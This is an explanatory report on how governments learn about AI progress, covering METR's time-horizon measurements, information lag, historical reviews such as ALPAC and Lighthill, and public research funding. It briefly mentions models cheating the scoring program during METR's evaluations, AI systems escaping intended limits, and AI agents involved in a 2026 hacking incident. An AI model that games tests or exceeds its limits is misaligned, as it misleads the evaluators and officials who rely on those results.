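# How Governments Obtain Technical Information on AI Progress

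## What governments need to know about AI, and how information goes out of date

Governments need technical facts about artificial intelligence (AI) to decide whether to regulate a kind of system, which computer chips to keep from a rival country, and how to protect public networks against AI-assisted hacking. A few private companies develop the most capable systems, which change within months. Officials therefore depend on other people for most of what they know about the technology.

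Governments have learned about AI progress through channels such as research they fund, reviews they commission, chief scientists, advisory bodies, advisers to parliaments, public institutes that test AI models, laws that require companies to report, international scientific panels and classified testing.

### Models, training and release

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or computer code. To train a model, a developer starts with random numbers and has computers adjust them repeatedly, first so that the model predicts text well and later so that it scores well on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).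 Lawmakers often write thresholds in FLOP because a company can calculate a model's training compute before training it, but nobody can know the model's abilities until there is something to test.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one in 2026. When a company releases a model, it usually lets customers use it over the internet and keeps the weights on its own computers. If the company also publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone, including a government, can download and test it without asking permission.

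A company can also use a model internally without releasing it, typically to write code and run experiments for the next one. In early November 2026 the US company Anthropic had three recent unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The result depends partly on elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability, for example by giving it tools or more computing time. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is.

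### Five kinds of information

A government may want to know any of the following, and an answer to one is seldom an answer to another.

- What published research shows. Anyone can read the papers, but they contain only what the researchers and their employers chose to publish.
- What a released model can do. A government can buy access like any other customer and run its own evaluations, if it has people who know how.
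- What an unreleased model can do. Only the company's staff know this at first hand, along with any outsiders whom the company lets in.
- What goes into development: compute, money and staff, and now AI itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of the company's own work, lists coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks in many steps) as an input beside data, human labour and compute. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, at list prices. Figures of this sort help more with predicting the next models than with describing the present ones.
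- What has gone wrong. An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or has escaped its intended limits. In July 2026, for example, AI agents took part in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers. A test of a model's abilities would not have told an official that this had happened.

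### Lag and incompleteness

Lag is the time between a change in AI and the moment a decision-maker has usable information about it. Several delays contribute to it. A company may use a model for months before releasing it. Testers then need time to evaluate it, someone has to write up the results, an adviser condenses them, and a minister reads the summary when the matter reaches the agenda.

A government's information is incomplete when relevant facts never reach it. A company may keep its evidence confidential, or nobody may have run the test that would answer the question.

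Recent information can still be badly incomplete, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, works with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November, so their newest evidence was about a week old. The company gave them data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae, in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence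 that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. An official with the public version therefore had a very recent conclusion but little means of checking it. METR also could not have insisted on access, which is at the company's discretion, as Mother Jones pointed out in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Missing information can also distort estimates of how fast AI is changing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed that one can still argue from Anthropic's public models alone that the rate of progress has stayed the same, apart from one jump. With the newest internal models included, that argument no longer holds, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

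### How METR measures a time horizon

Quantifying lag requires a measure of AI ability with a natural unit and a long enough record. The most widely used is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

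METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, an average that one very slow person raises only slightly. Where nobody has a reliable timing, METR uses an expert's estimate. METR then gives the model tools, tunes the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program instead of doing the work. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

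The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and one can write the curve as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply the curve falls and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. METR also reports the point at which the curve crosses 80%, which is always a shorter task.

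A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on a particular task can be very different. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

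The measure has been hard to maintain because models keep outgrowing the tasks. METR's revised task set of January 2026 had 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from longer and harder tasks. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, from about one hour in March 2025, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

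### What a delay costs

Suppose that a measure doubles every D months and that an official's information is L months old. In L months the measure has gone through L/D doublings, so the old figure is too low by a factor of

2^(L/D)

A doubling time of 3.6 months means about 3.3 doublings a year, so year-old information is out by a factor of about 10. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a slower rate for cybersecurity tasks up to 2025, with a doubling time of at most roughly eight months, which makes the factor at least about 2.8.

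| Measure | Doubling time | 3 months old | 6 months old | 12 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks to 2025, UK AI Security Institute | 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Time horizon 2019–2025, METR | 196 days | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Time horizon since 2023, as of January 2026, METR | 131 days | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Time horizon since 2024, as of January 2026, METR | 89 days | 2.0 | 4.1 | 17 |
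| Time horizon, November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues | 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |

An official who can tolerate an error of a factor of two needs information less than one doubling time old, which allows eight months at AISI's rate and less than four at METR's latest. Testing takes little of that time. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, two weeks of evaluation makes a result about 9% too low, while six months of drafting, clearance and waiting for a committee to meet makes it too low by a factor of three.

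### Limits of the calculation

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time has changed, as the table shows. Some of the change comes from the choice of tasks rather than from the models. For the period since 2023, METR's old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days and its new one gave 131. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November figure still works out at tenfold a year. Forecasters have also erred by underestimating progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls a median guess of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its list in February, was already at about 12 hours.

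Reported horizons grew by a factor of 27 in the 20 months since March 2025, whereas the latest doubling time, applied to the whole period, implies a factor of 47. The comparison is rough because the horizons were measured on different sets of tasks, but it is a reason to treat the tenfold error as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

A new figure can be as inaccurate as an outdated one. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a wider spread than the error from a year's lag.

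The tasks also leave out much of what people do at work, because a program has to be able to score them. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small and unrepresentative, that the measure gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR has conceded part of this and included some tasks that need judgment in its November report. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

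Figures from inside the companies also suggest a gap between benchmark results and real work. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's measure, agents have similar odds of success on self-contained tasks that would take a person a day or more. The gap looks wider at 80% reliability. The commentator Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach that level only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. An extrapolation from METR's benchmark would suggest tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The 16-minute figure includes Naam's correction for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

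These objections cast more doubt on estimates of AI's ability than on the claim that it is changing rapidly. OpenAI's 46% was 23% in March, so seven-month-old figures on real research work would also have badly misled an official. But Naam finds that the length of real tasks agents can handle has grown much more slowly than the benchmark forecasts implied. The factor of 10 is best read as an estimate for self-contained technical tasks with checkable answers. It is probably smaller for most other work, but nobody has comparable data over time to calculate it.

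Many decisions do not depend on the latest level of AI capability. A ministry that wants to know whether a particular chatbot gives safe medical advice needs a good test of that chatbot, and the test stays valid for as long as the ministry uses the same version. A parliament can require companies to report serious incidents without knowing this month's time horizon. Lag does the most harm when a government plans to act once models gain a particular ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided. That harm is easier to measure in months than in doublings. If models gain the ability in March and the responsible minister learns of it in September, the country has gone half a year without the precautions the government had planned.

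## Paying for the research and commissioning reviews, 1958–1995

From the early 1960s the US government learned about new AI research by paying for it. It had founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) within the Department of Defense in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, to prevent further technological surprises. In 1962 ARPA opened an Information Processing Techniques Office for computing. From then until the 1990s the agency provided most of the country's support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Officials who had no contact with researchers through funding relied on reviews they commissioned from scientists.

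### How an ARPA manager kept up with AI

The office's first director, J.C.R. Licklider, was a psychologist from the consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. There he spent four or five hours a day at a computer and hired two founders of AI, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, as consultants. He told Aspray and Norberg (*J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, 1988) that when he arrived at ARPA in October 1962, he had a secretary, a budget of about $14 million and one existing contract.

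Licklider estimated that a research group needed at least $300,000 to do anything useful, and that he could afford about ten groups. He wanted several of them close together, as they were around Boston, because when a single group reported a result, nobody knew whether to believe it. He chose whom to fund based more on the people than on their universities. He listened to talks at computer meetings, asked researchers he trusted who else was good, and travelled constantly. On visits he looked at unfinished work and explained what he hoped someone would build. He said that "everything I knew I got either from thinking myself or from visiting labs".

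The office made decisions quickly. It did not send proposals out for peer review, and a programme manager had to persuade only the directors of the office and of ARPA, as the National Research Council describes. Other military research offices turned the decisions into contracts and chased the progress reports. Licklider remembered one idea becoming a contract in two weeks. Robert Taylor, who took over the office in 1966, told Pelkey (2017) that he got roughly a million dollars for the Arpanet computer network in a conversation of about 15 minutes.

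The office also held yearly meetings at which its contractors presented results and argued about them. *ARPA Contractors Meeting* (McCarthy, 1974) summarized a year of work at Stanford in four pages for the February 1974 meeting. Managers could also try some of the results themselves. Taylor had three terminals in his office, each connected to a different ARPA-supported computer system, according to History of Computer Communications. Licklider got a terminal only in his last days at the Pentagon, but generals and admirals came to play with it under his successor, Ivan Sutherland. Sutherland had to move it into a room big enough for one person because an admiral would not use it where junior officers could see that he did not know how.

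Many managers came from universities for about two years and then went back to research. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) lists Licklider at ARPA until 1964, at IBM until 1967, and then in charge of Project MAC, the large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that he had funded from ARPA. He returned to run the ARPA office in 1974. People who moved like this knew about results and failures probably weeks or months before anyone published them.

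### What ARPA's managers missed

The same closeness made the managers poor judges of the field as a whole. Licklider called himself "a true believer in my own propaganda". He avoided funding his old firm but still chose among people he knew and liked. He was also careful to stay within his own knowledge, and once turned down a mathematical proposal he thought was good, because he could not tell whether the idea was new.

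The knowledge also did not spread far within the government. A senior Pentagon official believed that the National Security Agency already had the kind of interactive computing that Licklider wanted to develop. Licklider had to check for himself and found that it did not. By 1975 ARPA had spent more than $50 million on AI, and its new director, George Heilmeier, wanted to know what national defence had gained from it. Most defence officials who were asked said that they did not know or that there had been no gain. Outgoing heads of the computing office had usually chosen their successors, but when Licklider left for the second time, Heilmeier appointed a colonel instead, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*.

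ARPA could pay for a project and still not know whether it had succeeded. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, then head of the office, committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that would understand continuous speech. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but his advisers, including Licklider, recommended 1,000, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Five years later HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had worked out the details of the test at the start, and researchers and managers disagreed about the result. DARPA dropped the planned second phase.

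When DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, managers and researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards then ran evaluations every year, which drew in companies and universities from abroad as well as the contractors. The National Research Council credits the evaluations with spreading the best techniques quickly, though they may also have narrowed the range of approaches people tried.

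### The ALPAC report on machine translation

Machine translation was an early case of a government asking outsiders to assess a technology. US agencies wanted to read Russian science and had been paying for programs to translate it. The Office of Naval Research commissioned Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States*, which also covered Great Britain. Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem himself, became known for arguing that good translation needs knowledge of the world. For example, a reader of "the box is in the pen" knows that the pen must be a child's playpen because a box does not fit inside a writing pen, a fact that a dictionary and a grammar do not contain.

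In April 1964, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation. John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired the committee, and its members included linguists and computer scientists, some with experience of machine translation. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), opens with a letter dated August 1965, so the work took about 16 months.

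The committee spent much of its effort on demand for translation. It counted government translators, added up what agencies spent on translation, asked whether there was a shortage, and looked at how long a scientist would need to learn Russian. It also had an experiment in which the psychologist John Carroll asked readers to score human and machine translations for intelligibility and for how well they preserved the information in the original. Hutchins (1996) judges that this study, one of 20 appendices to a 34-page report, had as much influence as the report itself.

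The committee found no shortage of translators. It concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect", as Nelson (1967) reported. Human translation was cheaper if more than 20 people were going to read a document. But the committee admitted that it could not assess how difficult and expensive it was to correct machine output by hand, as the translation company Pangeanic points out. This was a large gap because corrected output was the realistic alternative to a human translator.

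Funding for translation research fell sharply. Nelson listed only a few remaining American projects, at the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA, though work also continued at Wayne State University. The committee had recommended more computer-based research on language as a science, but funders paid far more attention to its verdict on translation. The Air Force kept using its own translation machine until 1970, then replaced it with the newer SYSTRAN system. Clumsy translations were apparently still useful to analysts who only needed the gist of a Russian paper.

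### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, had to decide how much AI research to support. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for a survey that would help the council with grant applications, as McCarthy recounts in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow, had no background in AI. He spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers in AI and neighbouring fields. He offered the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view that might help council members prepare to study specialists' reports.

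Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning programs for practical jobs. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between the two, largely the building of robots. He accepted the aims of A and C but found many of the results disappointing, and he saw little justification for B.

His main technical argument was about combinatorial explosion. If a program has b possible moves at each step, and a solution takes n steps, the number of sequences it may have to search is

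b^n

With ten possible moves at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. A general method could therefore solve a toy problem but be useless on a real one, unless a person supplied enough knowledge of the subject to rule out most of the moves in advance. Lighthill thought AI's successes were due mainly to that knowledge, which came from other disciplines.

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey and comments by four other scientists. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, defended category B as basic research with aims of its own. Donald Michie, who had the most at stake because he led robot research at Edinburgh, presented robots as experiments rather than products. A machine with a camera and a hand lets researchers find out whether programs for seeing, planning and moving work together, which they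 cannot learn by testing each program alone. By 1973 the Edinburgh robot, Freddy, could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories left no room for what McCarthy considered the main scientific purpose of AI, the study of problem-solving in general, whether or not it had an application or resembled anything in a brain. Lighthill had in effect defined robots as machines that served neither of the purposes he accepted, so his conclusion that they were pointless followed from his definition. Researchers had also known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and much of their work tried to get round it. Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers, which made his judgments hard to check. McCarthy did think the field had faults, including too many papers that announced a program had done something new without explaining what anyone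 had learned from it.

The council cut its support, and for most of the next decade British AI research survived mainly at a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. It is hard to say how much of this was Lighthill's doing, because the Edinburgh researchers were also quarrelling among themselves. The survey also had effects in the United States, where a Defense Department panel that included leading AI researchers raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money from robotics to work with a clear military use. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 was already pushing it that way by limiting the department to research of direct military relevance. Even so, according to the National Research Council, AI funding for the three main university centres did not fall much.

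### What an outside reviewer can see

Outsiders were better placed to compare AI with what its researchers had promised than ARPA managers, who had friends in the laboratories and reputations tied to the programme. ALPAC also asked whether the government needed more translation at all, a question that no visit to a laboratory would have answered. Lighthill was at least partly right about knowledge. The most successful AI programs of the following decade were expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, for example, helped doctors diagnose blood infections but worked only within that narrow subject.

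The reviewers were much less able to tell a dead end from slow progress. SRI, a research institute in California, suffered when DARPA turned away from robotics, but the planning and vision methods it had developed for its robot Shakey proved to have lasting value. A reviewer could establish in two months of reading that Shakey was not useful, but not which parts of the work would be useful later.

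More expertise might not have solved this. DARPA's own managers gave up on the speech programme in the 1970s, though the leading commercial dictation software of the late 1990s descended directly from its work. The safest findings in both reviews were about the present. ALPAC had written only of the "immediate" prospect, but the field lost funding for many years.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the response to it

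In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign researchers to Tokyo to hear about a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines would use many processors at once to reason from stored knowledge, and people would be able to talk to them in ordinary language. Work started in 1982 at a new research institute.

The British delegation came home worried, and the government asked a committee under John Alvey, of British Telecom, what to do. In 1983 the government approved a five-year, £350 million programme, with £200 million from public funds and the rest from companies. The Alvey programme covered chips, software, user interface design and AI, which it called "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Ten years after Lighthill's survey, the British government was again paying for AI on a large scale, this time because of another country's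 plans.

In the United States, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program in 1983 and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, date the program to 1983–1993. Competition from Japan was part of the reason for the program and made it easier to get the money from Congress, but DARPA's managers also had military projects in mind, including a self-driving land vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

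The information behind this reaction was good on Japan's intentions, because Japan had published its goals and foreign researchers could visit. But nobody, in Japan or elsewhere, knew whether the goals were achievable. The project's main phase ended in 1992, after the government had spent roughly $400 million. The project had produced working parallel computers and trained many researchers, but it had not produced the conversational machines of the original plan. The ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

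The American programme ran into similar trouble. Companies had begun selling expensive computers designed for LISP, then the main programming language of AI, but these soon could not compete with ordinary workstations. Contractors struggled to meet the milestones of the big military projects. The effort was not entirely wasted, because the yearly speech evaluations began under this programme. In 1982 there were no Japanese machines to test, although a government would have learned more about how far ahead Japan was from testing them than from reading Japanese plans.

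### Congress's Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress had to vote on programmes like these without a research agency of its own. In 1963, Senator Edward Bartlett complained that the president could draw on the whole scientific community for advice while Congress had no independent source, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Congress created the office in 1972.

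According to the reference article *Office of Technology Assessment*, a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office. The director sat on the board without a vote, and a council of outside experts advised the board on request. The office had about 200 staff. Two-thirds were researchers, and 58% of the researchers had doctorates.

A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, often together with the senior member from the other party. The staff checked that they had the people to do it, that they could add something useful, and that interest was broad and bipartisan. The director then took a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead. Staff did the research and writing, with a panel of outside experts and interested parties to advise them, and the board reviewed each major study before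 release. All this took one to two years, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*. The office produced nearly 800 reports, by the count of Coates, in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 and wanted to cut spending, including Congress's own. Senator Connie Mack argued that the Office of Technology Assessment duplicated information available from other agencies, such as the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Amo Houghton, a Republican on the office's board, replied that no other agency could take on the work, and the head of the General Accounting Office agreed that doing so was "not too feasible" while his agency was losing staff and money (*Los Angeles Times*, 1995). The office closed on 29 September 1995. In 2019 the House of Representatives voted $6 million to revive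 it, but the final act included none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* recounts that critics had also called the office partisan, unfocused and often too slow to help Congress. A committee could finish with a bill before a two-year study arrived, but the office's staff could brief the committee before the study was complete, and members could get quick answers from the Congressional Research Service. The office existed for questions that needed more technical depth, many of which came back to Congress year after year.

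Whether two years is too long for a study depends on how fast its subject changes. Licklider and his colleagues estimated around 1960 that the computing power a given sum could buy was doubling every two years. At that rate, a two-year study would understate computing power by a factor of two by the time it came out, which is tolerable for most legislation. At the latest growth rate METR reports for AI time horizons, the error would be a factor of about 100.

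The office's view of AI in the 1980s held up well. In 1985, when many companies were investing heavily in expert systems, it described these systems as the first real commercial products of some 25 years of AI research, but found serious weaknesses that only fundamental breakthroughs could fix. Over the next few years, some of these companies found that a small change in knowledge or working practice could make a system useless.

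## Public research funding after AI moved into companies, 2012–2026

In 2012 a university could still produce one of the world's best AI systems. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. The training took about a week on two graphics chips made for video games. Google bought their start-up the next year. Over the following decade most of the leading work moved into companies, and governments that funded university research saw less and less of that work.

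### How far the frontier has moved

Nur Ahmed and Neil Thompson of MIT and Muntasir Wahed of Virginia Tech measured the shift of AI research into companies in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, published in *Science* in 2023. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across 20 standard tests, companies, alone or with universities, held the best result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. In 2021, company models for recognising images were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. In *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, published by Brookings, the same researchers attribute companies' lead mainly to money. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone in 2019.

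The gap has since widened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6%), universities produced one, companies and universities produced five together, and other organisations produced two. The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for reasons such as record results or frequent citation, so the list is not a census, though only a very different selection would change these proportions much.

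Training costs explain much of this. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the hardware and energy to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $40 million. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost about $490 million. Both figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. Companies get much of their knowledge about which methods work from those experiments, and outsiders see few of them.

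New AI PhDs have lately become less likely to join companies. In North America, companies hired 21% of them in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. The share peaked at 77% in 2022, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, and fell to about 63% in 2024, when universities hired 32%. The number joining companies stayed flat over those two years, while the total number of new PhDs rose 22% and universities took the increase. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* incorrectly describes the industry share, rather than the number, as flat since 2022. Government's share has been below 5% throughout. For an agency that needs staff who can read the technical literature, that is probably a more serious problem than the balance between companies and universities.

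### What an agency learns from its grants

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the largest federal funder of university research in computing. Its officials get technical information at each stage of a grant. The agency publishes a call for proposals, and researchers respond by describing their latest results and what they want to try next, often before they have published any of it. These proposals give the agency its earliest information in the process, and it can learn even from the ones it rejects. Outside experts score the proposals, and a programme officer, sometimes a scientist on loan from a university, weighs the scores and recommends which projects to fund. The funded researchers then send yearly progress reports, and the programme officer can phone them with questions.

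The Alignment Project, which AISI runs with other funders, pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Selecting and advising projects gave AISI a lot of information, nearly all of which it would have missed if it had only bought finished papers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's staff shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets before outside reviewers assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 the project awarded £27 million to 60 of them, so AISI had also discussed about 40 unfunded projects in detail. AISI's researchers can stay in contact with the funded applicants as advisers.

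The project took seven months from launch to awards, while NSF took a year to choose an operator for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers computing time, data and models. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited proposals on 2 September 2025, with a deadline in February, and NSF announced the award on 1 September 2026. With a year's delay, a research proposal about the weaknesses of current models could be out of date before the money arrived, though the delay matters little for a contract to run a computing service.

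The subject of a grant limits what the funder can learn from it. In 2025, NSF, together with the bank Capital One and the chip maker Intel, announced $100 million for five AI institutes and a hub that connects them. The institutes work on mental health, new materials, science education, drug development and how people and AI work together. Officials should learn a good deal from the institutes' progress reports about how AI performs in those fields, but not much about what the next frontier model will be able to do.

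DARPA has used a more direct method, holding a contest. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 with $29.5 million in prizes, asked teams to build systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated use of their models. DARPA planted flaws in the software so it could count how many the systems found. By its count, the finalists found 86% in August 2025, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, though the tasks had changed. As with the speech evaluations of the 1980s, officials could see the results for themselves. However, the contest only tested tools built on released models, so officials learned nothing from it about the models companies were still developing.

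Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) borrows more from DARPA's early years, giving its programme directors much of the freedom that ARPA's managers had in the 1960s. One of its programmes, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million to look for mathematical guarantees of how AI systems behave. ARIA is also tied to the industry through its chair, who took a post at Anthropic. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) raised this as a conflict of interest.

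### Cuts at the National Science Foundation

The American grant system is shrinking while officials' need for information grows. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reported in April that NSF was making fewer new awards than in fiscal 2025, when thousands of grants were cancelled. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress for $3.96 billion for NSF, 54.7% less than the year before. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $655 million for AI. NSF expects it could fund 7% of competitive proposals with this budget, down from 18%, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

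Officials can still learn from rejected proposals, so a lower success rate does not immediately reduce what they know. But a researcher with a one-in-14 chance of funding may stop applying, and fewer grants mean fewer progress reports. The National Science Board oversees NSF and is responsible for *Science and Engineering Indicators*, a statistical report on American research. President Trump dismissed all 22 of its members in April 2026, and every seat was still empty in early July.

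### Public computers and company clusters

Governments have tried to keep university researchers near the frontier by buying computers for them to share. Britain's largest is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It is the country's fastest supercomputer, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, the chip analysts usually use as a unit of AI computing power. UK AISI reported in 2023 that the government taskforce it grew out of had helped to set up the machine.

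xAI trained Grok 4 on its Colossus cluster in Memphis, using about 246 million H100-hours by Epoch AI's estimate. Isambard-AI would need more than five years to do the same work, if it ran without a break and nobody else used it. Colossus, with about 200,000 chips in 2025, could do it in under two months. The British government has promised to expand its public AI computing 20-fold by 2030, which sounds like a lot but comes to about 1.8-fold a year. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI.

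NAIRR is a service rather than a single machine. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center has $35 million over five years to run it, and that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The award pays for coordination, a website, training and user support. Other federal programmes, universities and companies provide much of the rest.

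| Public spending or company cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million |
| NAIRR operations, five years | $35 million |
| NSF's 2025 awards for AI institutes, with company partners | $100 million |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million |
| Final training run of Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | $490 million |
| All AI research at NSF, request for 2027 | $655 million |
| NSF's whole discretionary budget, request for 2027 | $3.96 billion |
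| OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, Epoch AI's estimate | $5 billion |

These sums buy different things, and a university group can do useful work without a frontier-sized cluster. But NSF could not afford to repeat OpenAI's 2024 experiments even if it stopped funding everything else.

### Why published research is a weaker guide

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and anyone who could follow the mathematics could learn how it worked. When OpenAI described GPT-4 in 2023, it left out the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. Many companies now do the same. In 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code and fully opened the code for four. The two groups were about equal in size in 2020. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index,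 which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University.

The literature also increasingly comes from people who do not build frontier models. Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11%. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022, but six of the top 100 of 2024. The 2024 list may change as citations accumulate, though probably not enough to explain the fall. An official who reads the leading papers carefully will learn a lot about university research but may learn little about how the best models work.

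Companies also publish late. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategic. Summaries of the literature take even longer to appear. For example, Stanford HAI's 2026 count of publications ends with 2024.

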